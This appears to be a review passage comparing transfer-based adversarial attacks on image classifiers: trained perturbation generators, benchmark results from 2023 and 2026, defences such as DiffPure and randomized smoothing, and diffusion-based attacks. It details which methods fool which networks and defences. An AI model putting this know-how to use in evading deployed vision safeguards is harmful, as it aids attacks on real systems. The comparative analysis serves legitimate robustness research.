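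### One texture, whatever the image

Some early generators, such as the perturbation version of the ATN, tended to put nearly the same pattern on every photograph, and feature losses did not fix this. Nakka and Alahi (2025) found in *NAT* that two feature-based generators, including the one from Nakka's earlier work with Salzmann, covered different images with the same circular texture.

Nakka and Alahi looked for the cause in the VGG-16 layer that the earlier generator had attacked. This layer has 512 channels, which they call neurons, each the output of one filter. The perturbation strongly disturbed one neuron and moderately disturbed a handful of others, while 424 (83%) barely changed. They then computed the images that most excite the eight most disturbed neurons, and all eight showed similar circular patterns. The loss adds up squared changes over the whole layer, so a generator can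 apparently do well by greatly changing a few related neurons. The attack has less to disturb in a classifier that makes little use of circular textures.

Their method, NAT, trains a separate generator for each neuron. The loss is the same squared distance, computed for that neuron alone. They first trained all 512 generators on about 3% of the ImageNet training set, which took 15 minutes per generator, or about 128 hours in total. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121, then trained the best 40 on the full set.

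The next table compares the average fooling rates of the top-ranked generator and older methods on 41 ImageNet classifiers. Every generator used VGG-16 as its surrogate and a limit of 10.

| Method | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| Relativistic loss | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| *Beyond ImageNet Attack* | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% |
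| Nakka and Salzmann | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% |
| NAT, one generator | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |

NAT's single generator beat the best older method by 12 to 18 points on the first and third groups but by only 6 points on the transformers, where even its fooling rate was low. Nakka and Salzmann's feature loss did worse than GAP on the transformers. Transformers may depend less on the textures that convolutional networks share.

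Nakka and Alahi trained the generator for the GAP row themselves, and they describe GAP's loss as ordinary cross-entropy. If they left out the extra logarithm in the original loss, their version of GAP was slightly different.

The results for individual neurons give the explanation some support. The generator for neuron 241 produced a texture much like the one from the older feature losses and averaged 43.4% across the 41 classifiers, about the same as Nakka and Salzmann's generator. The generator for neuron 391 averaged 64.4%. Both used the same layer, surrogate and type of loss, so the choice of texture alone can change the average by about 20 points.

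However, this also suggests that repetition was not in itself the problem. Each NAT generator has its own texture, and the attack gets its variety from using many generators. The single-generator results come from finding a better texture. The 40 fully trained generators, which were the best of 512, averaged between 39.6% and 64.4%, so targeting an arbitrarily chosen neuron might work no better than using the older losses.

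The search used DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 41 test classifiers, but this had only a modest effect. Ranking the generators on VGG-16 would have put neuron 329 first, and its generator averaged 56.4%, compared with 60.6% for the one selected using DenseNet-121. After the brief training, all 512 generators fooled VGG-16 at high rates but differed widely on DenseNet-121, so success on the surrogate is a weak predictor of which texture will transfer.

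NAT's fooling rate is much higher if an attacker can submit ten versions of each image and needs only one to succeed. It rises to 93.9% on the convolutional networks, 44.9% on the transformers and 74.1% on the third group. These figures measure the value of having different textures, and they can't be compared directly with GAP's because the older methods had only one try per image.

### Frequencies and guide images

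Another approach uses spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness and colour vary across an image. Smooth shading is low-frequency and fine grain is high-frequency. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) argue in *FACL-Attack* that low and high frequencies differ between image domains, while mid-frequency features are more widely shared. During training, their method randomises the low and high frequencies and pushes apart the mid-frequency features of the clean and perturbed images. These steps are used only during training, so they don't slow the finished generator.

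Nakka and Alahi compared this method with others on classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, which were 90.8% accurate on clean images. GAP lowered accuracy to 69.8%, the relativistic loss to 70.7%, Nakka and Salzmann's loss to 50.1%, *FACL-Attack* to 44.1% and NAT's top generator to 40.9%. The frequency method improved on the plain feature losses. But the best frequencies may depend on the classifier, because the blurring in the 2019 experiments strengthened attacks on defended networks but weakened them on ordinary ones.

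*AIM* (2025) attributes weak transfer to "context-specific overfitting", in which the generator overfits to the training data or the surrogate. Its generator receives a second image as a guide, which small added modules use to scale and shift the generator's internal features. This is meant to supply semantic information that the training set and surrogate lack. Better transfer would be consistent with this diagnosis, but it could also come from the extra input or the added layers.

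### Which explanations have an ablation behind them?

The relativistic loss has the cleanest ablation because only the loss changed. Another group reproduced the gain with the same surrogate, but it disappeared with three other surrogates. The ablation is stronger evidence that the loss helps than that the gradient argument explains why.

The comparison of layers and the nearly equal white-box scores show that training against intermediate features rather than final outputs improves transfer in convolutional networks. The transformer results show that intermediate features do not always transfer better.

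Distribution matching improved targeted transfer on its own in a step-by-step ablation, though only for one pair of networks. The MoCo experiment shows that targeted transfer is possible without class boundaries, but it does not show that class boundaries caused the earlier failures.

NAT's comparison of neurons isolates the effect of the texture fairly well, but it doesn't separate the benefit of training on one neuron from the benefit of choosing among 512 candidates. Separating them would require a search of the same size using the older losses.

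The frequency and guide-image explanations are consistent with the better scores but haven't yet been shown to be correct. Nearly all these papers also make some form of the broad claim that generators overfit their surrogate. This claim fits the high white-box rates and lower transfer rates, but it doesn't predict which surrogate or layer will work. Changing the surrogate also often affected the results as much as changing the loss did.

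## How do trained generators compare with image-by-image attacks under common tests?

Two large benchmarks have tested both trained generators and image-by-image attacks, but neither includes an ATN or GAP in its table of generators, so the results concern their successors. The benchmarks appear to disagree, as every generator in the 2023 benchmark did clearly worse than a well-tuned iterative attack, while the best generator in the 2026 benchmark beat nearly all the iterative attacks.

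### The 2023 test

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, a benchmark with more than 30 attacks. They picked 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten test classifiers labelled correctly, set a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255, and measured the classifiers' accuracy on the attacked images, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. All the attacks in the table used ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

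| Attack | Three older convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | All ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate features (Nakka and Salzmann) | 9.3% | 81.2% | 52.9% |
| *Beyond ImageNet Attack* | 26.3% | 91.0% | 68.2% |
| Relativistic loss | 41.3% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Distribution matching (Naseer and colleagues) | 45.1% | 94.3% | 77.9% |
| Hierarchical generative networks | 55.6% | 91.4% | 80.2% |
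| Tuned iterative attack | 6.8% | 45.8% | 31.1% |

TA-Bench labels the best generator "GAPF", which is easy to mistake for GAP. It cites Nakka and Salzmann's paper for this generator, so it is their intermediate-feature method. The two weakest generators were built for targeted attacks, but TA-Bench counts any wrong label as a success, so their scores are little evidence of how well they perform targeted attacks.

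The tuned attack takes 100 steps per image. At each step it adds random noise, drops half of the perturbation's patches, resizes and pads the image, and shifts it by up to three pixels. It then takes a gradient step with momentum. The randomness makes the perturbation less dependent on details that matter only to the surrogate.

Li and colleagues found this recipe by trying many combinations on the same ten classifiers, which may have given it an advantage. But the ten best combinations were within one percentage point of each other, so choosing the best one made little difference. The attack's weaker results in their test on 15 other classifiers are a better reason for caution. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the tuned attack left those classifiers with 52.4% accuracy, compared with 35.7% for the original ten. Several of the 15 are larger networks that may be harder to fool, and the test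 did not include the generators.

The plain iterative attack left 87.8% accuracy, but this figure was measured with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and covers only the nine other classifiers. The generators left between 58.0% and 83.3% on the same nine. The change of surrogate probably isn't important, since the tuned attack left 34.3% on these nine with ResNet-152 and 35.7% with ResNet-50. So the generators appear to beat the plain iterative attack and lose to the tuned one.

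Most of that loss came from newer architectures. Nakka and Salzmann's generator was 35 points behind the tuned attack on the four transformers, but only 2.5 points behind on the three older convolutional networks. It was slightly ahead on one of those three, VGG-19.

### The 2026 test

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 16 out of 255. Their "attack success" figure is an error rate. They sorted the attacks into six categories. The table lists the plain iterative attack first, then the attack with the best average in each category.

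| Category | Best attack | All 13 tests | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | – | 27.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| Better gradient steps | MEF | 77.5% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| Transformed inputs | OPS | 91.2% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Different loss | BFA | 71.6% | 73.5% | 52.3% |
| Trained generators and related methods | Nakka and Salzmann | 75.1% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
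| Modified surrogate | DRA | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Several surrogates | MBA | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% |

Only five of the nearly one hundred attacks in the other categories had a higher average than Nakka and Salzmann's generator, even though it was first published in 2021. The generator trained with the relativistic loss came second among the generators with 69.6%, and the others were far behind. The strongest attack overall, OPS, applies random transformations and small random perturbations while it computes its gradients. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, so that the surrogate's gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely.

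The averages include the surrogate, and this helps the plain attack more than the generator. Without ResNet-50, the plain attack's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%, while the generator's falls only from 75.1% to 73.0%. The multi-surrogate category benefits most, because its attacks could use four of the eight ordinary classifiers as surrogates.

It isn't clear which surrogate each generator used. The benchmark uses ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise, and the caption of the generator table doesn't name a surrogate. But the scores suggest that the generators didn't all use the same one. A generator trained against ResNet-50 would normally do best on ResNet-50, but the dSVA generator, which normally trains against two transformers, fooled ResNet-50 on only 68.0% of images and VGG-16 on 90.3%. GE-AdvGAN had almost the same pattern.

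Nakka and Salzmann's generator reached at least 98.4% on all four convolutional networks, so its scores can't be used to identify which one was the surrogate. The choice of surrogate matters because, in their own experiments with paintings, changing it moved the method's average by as much as 21 points, which is more than the method's lead over most rivals in the 2026 test.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

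The two benchmarks give similar results for the plain iterative attack when the perturbation limit is the same. Li and colleagues repeated their iterative attacks at a limit of 16 out of 255. The plain attack, computed on ResNet-50, caused errors on 23.0% of images, averaged over nine other classifiers. In the 2026 benchmark, the same attack caused errors on 19.6%, averaged over the seven ordinary classifiers other than ResNet-50.

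The tuned attack's error rate at this limit was 84.7%. Nakka and Salzmann's generator reached 87.5% on the seven ordinary classifiers of the 2026 test. These figures come from different classifiers and possibly different surrogates, so they don't show that the generator is better. They do suggest that the generator's high score in 2026 doesn't contradict its defeat in 2023.

The 2026 benchmark does not include an attack like the tuned one. Wang and colleagues chose not to combine techniques from different categories, and most of their iterative attacks add one idea to a standard momentum attack. Combining techniques can make an attack much stronger. In TA-Bench, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the momentum component alone left accuracy at 82.5%, while the full recipe reduced it to 35.7%.

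The number of steps also differed, with TA-Bench allowing 100 and the 2026 benchmark 10 for non-targeted attacks. An attack that uses one randomly altered copy of the image at each step probably needs many steps to average out the randomness, so a ten-step limit would weaken it. The limit doesn't affect a trained generator, because it doesn't work in steps.

The smaller limit in TA-Bench may have hurt the generators' results. Li and colleagues took the generators from their developers' public code repositories, and the published results for those methods were mostly for limits of 10 or 16. Dong and colleagues had already found that generators lose strength faster than iterative attacks as the limit shrinks. Testing the generators at 16 would have settled how much this mattered, but TA-Bench did not do so.

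The choice of classifiers had the same effect. Five of TA-Bench's ten classifiers are transformers or MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, and two more are recent convolutional designs. The four ordinary convolutional networks in the 2026 benchmark are all old designs, which generators fool easily.

Differences in image preparation seem less important. TA-Bench resized and cropped images as each classifier's developers recommend, a step many earlier papers skipped. This raised accuracy under the plain attack by only 1.6 points.

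### What counts as a fair comparison?

Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing their categories, because an attacker can often use several techniques together. The same is true of the methods in the table above. For instance, an attacker could run OPS on the surrogate that DRA fine-tuned, and their separate scores don't measure how well that would work. Generators are harder to combine with the other methods. Li and colleagues note that their tuned recipe can't be added directly to an attack that computes the perturbation in one pass, although a generator's training can include altered images, as Naseer and colleagues' did.

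Differences in computation are a bigger problem. Three iterative methods in TA-Bench average the gradients from many altered copies of the image at each step, though their designers had offered other explanations for their strength. When Li and colleagues gave simple baselines the same kinds of alteration and the same number of gradients, the baselines did slightly better than the three methods, whose strength therefore probably came from the averaging.

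One of those three methods, variance tuning, averages 52.7% in the 2026 benchmark. Several later attacks average only 36% to 40%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of unfair comparisons in the literature. But variance tuning usually computes about 20 gradients per step, so an attack that needs only one per step can be useful even if it scores lower.

The same reasoning favours generators, which need no gradients for a new image, while the tuned attack in TA-Bench needs 100. Neither benchmark fixes total computation or counts the generator's training, so the scores show which attack is strongest but not which is most effective for a given amount of computation. An attacker with millions of images might reasonably accept 75% instead of 91% if each image took almost no computation.

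### Where generators still fail

"Vision transformer" covers a wide range of networks, and generators do much better on some of them than on others. These are the error rates on the four in the 2026 benchmark:

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Relativistic loss | 38.3% | 44.6% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | 53.5% | 69.7% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
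| dSVA | 56.3% | 36.5% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

Nakka and Salzmann's generator fooled Visformer and Swin almost as often as it fooled convolutional networks. Visformer contains convolutional layers, and Swin restricts attention to small windows, so both may react to local textures more than ViT does. ViT was the hardest of the four to fool with most attacks. The generator fooled it on 53.5% of images, but OPS fooled it on 90.6%. At TA-Bench's smaller perturbation limit, the generator made a ViT misclassify 14.2% of images, compared with 50.5% for the tuned iterative attack.

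Training against transformers didn't solve the problem. dSVA did slightly better than Nakka and Salzmann's older method on ViT but much worse on the other three. On the eight ordinary classifiers, dSVA averaged 68.8%, compared with 89.0% for the older method. The dSVA average was also well below what Wu and colleagues had reported on their own set of classifiers at a smaller perturbation limit.

An adversarially trained classifier resisted the generators almost completely. Its error rate was 41.1% under Nakka and Salzmann's generator, compared with 40.0% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack in the benchmark, and 39.7% under the plain iterative attack. The other trained generators produced error rates between 38.4% and 42.5%. Since weak and strong attacks produced nearly the same error rates, most of the errors are probably on images that the classifier would also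 mislabel without an attack. Wang and colleagues do not report the error rate on clean images, which is needed to confirm this.

Iterative attacks mostly fail here too. Only DRA (70.8%) and OPS (60.9%) exceeded 51%. TA-Bench reports similar results for three stronger adversarially trained networks, though it didn't test generators on them. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 8, accuracy was still 95.6% under the plain attack and 94.2% under the tuned one. The lowest accuracy, 86.4%, came from using an adversarially trained surrogate, which might also help generators.

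The other four defences in the 2026 benchmark gave mixed results:

| Defence | Plain iterative attack | Nakka and Salzmann | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD, a denoiser trained on the classifier's features | 5.9% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| NRP, a network that cleans the image | 42.3% | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Randomized smoothing, which combines predictions on noisy copies | 26.2% | 29.4% | 85.7% |
| DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model | 8.7% | 26.0% | 75.3% |

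The generator got past HGD almost every time. But it barely improved on the plain attack under randomized smoothing, and DiffPure stopped most of its perturbations. Randomized smoothing and DiffPure both add random noise to the image, which may mask the fine texture that the generator relies on. However, DRA's results show that noise doesn't stop every transferred attack.

### Aiming at a label

Targeted generators were more competitive, at least on ordinary classifiers. Wang and colleagues ran iterative attacks for 300 steps on this task and again averaged results over all 13 tests. Naseer and colleagues' distribution matching reached a target accuracy of 29.9%, and the guide-image method *AIM* reached 23.2%. A third generator, M3D, reached 46.8%. It trains against two surrogates and reduces the disagreement between them, so the perturbation depends less on features specific to either one.

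The only iterative attack that did better than M3D was L2T, which averaged 56.6%. L2T learns which image transformations to apply as the attack proceeds. Although it was designed for non-targeted attacks, it beat every iterative method in the benchmark that was designed for targeted ones.

None of the three generators exceeded a 0.4% success rate on the adversarially trained classifier or under randomized smoothing. Even M3D made ViT predict the target class on only 32.5% of images.

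### Attacks built on diffusion models

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. Several recent attacks use one to keep the altered image natural-looking. These attacks often appear alongside trained generators, but most optimize each image separately, which is slower than running a trained generator. DiffAttack does this too, although the 2026 benchmark places it in the generator category. It averaged 48.2%, far below the best feed-forward generators.

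Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) got much higher scores in *Latent Transfer Attack*. Their attack compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It changes those numbers over 150 steps, averaging the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies at each step, and then decodes the result. The decoder tends to turn these changes into smooth, large-scale patterns instead of fine speckle.

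With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack caused an error rate of 89.9% on nine ordinary classifiers, including the surrogate. The rate was 71.3% on ViT, 57.6% on an adversarially trained classifier and 63.9% under DiffPure. All four rates are well above those of Nakka and Salzmann's generator in the 2026 benchmark. The two sets of results seem comparable, since DiffAttack's scores on the individual ordinary classifiers were nearly the same in both. But Shaar and colleagues' baselines included neither a trained generator nor OPS, which had done better on all three of the harder tests.

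Their attack could also change the image more, because it penalizes changes above 16 out of 255 rather than forbidding them. If no pixel value changes by more than 16, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the average squared change grows, is at least about 24.05 decibels. The attack's default version averaged 22.26 decibels, so at least some of its images must have exceeded the limit imposed on the pixel-based attacks.

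Even attacks that stay within this limit can leave visible traces. Shaar and colleagues showed images one at a time to eight people and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged clean images to be original 91.5% of the time, DiffAttack's images 57.0%, images from the paper's own attack 19.0%, and images from a recent pixel-based attack 11.5%. Eight people is a small sample, but a gap this large suggests that the 2026 benchmark's limit of 16 is too loose to guarantee that people won't notice the change.

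Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, replaced the pixel limit with a penalty on visible difference. Their attack changes only the smooth, low-frequency part of the diffusion model's internal image. Images made to fool ResNet-50 produced an average error rate of 62.7% on ten other classifiers, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack, 40.5% for an older pixel-based attack and 10.6% for clean images. The comparison again included no feed-forward generator, and its pixel-based baselines were not the strongest available.

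These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. DiffAttack fooled MobileNet-v2 on 77.1% of images and ViT on 51.2% in this test, but on only 51.3% and 30.7% in the 2026 benchmark, although both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Pan and colleagues also label their averages as excluding the surrogate, but those for the Inception-v3 surrogate include it. Removing it lowers their attack's average from 43.0% to 37.6%, which is still the best in that group.

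A diffusion model can also serve as a trained generator. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, trained one on adversarial images made for a VGG and a ViT, and guided it towards the image regions that both networks attend to. In principle, this addresses the generators' weakness on transformers. The paper at one point describes a single forward pass, but the attack it sets out generates several candidates at each denoising step and queries the victim classifier to choose between them. Its success rates therefore don't measure transfer alone, and can't be compared directly with those of a generator that doesn't query the victim.
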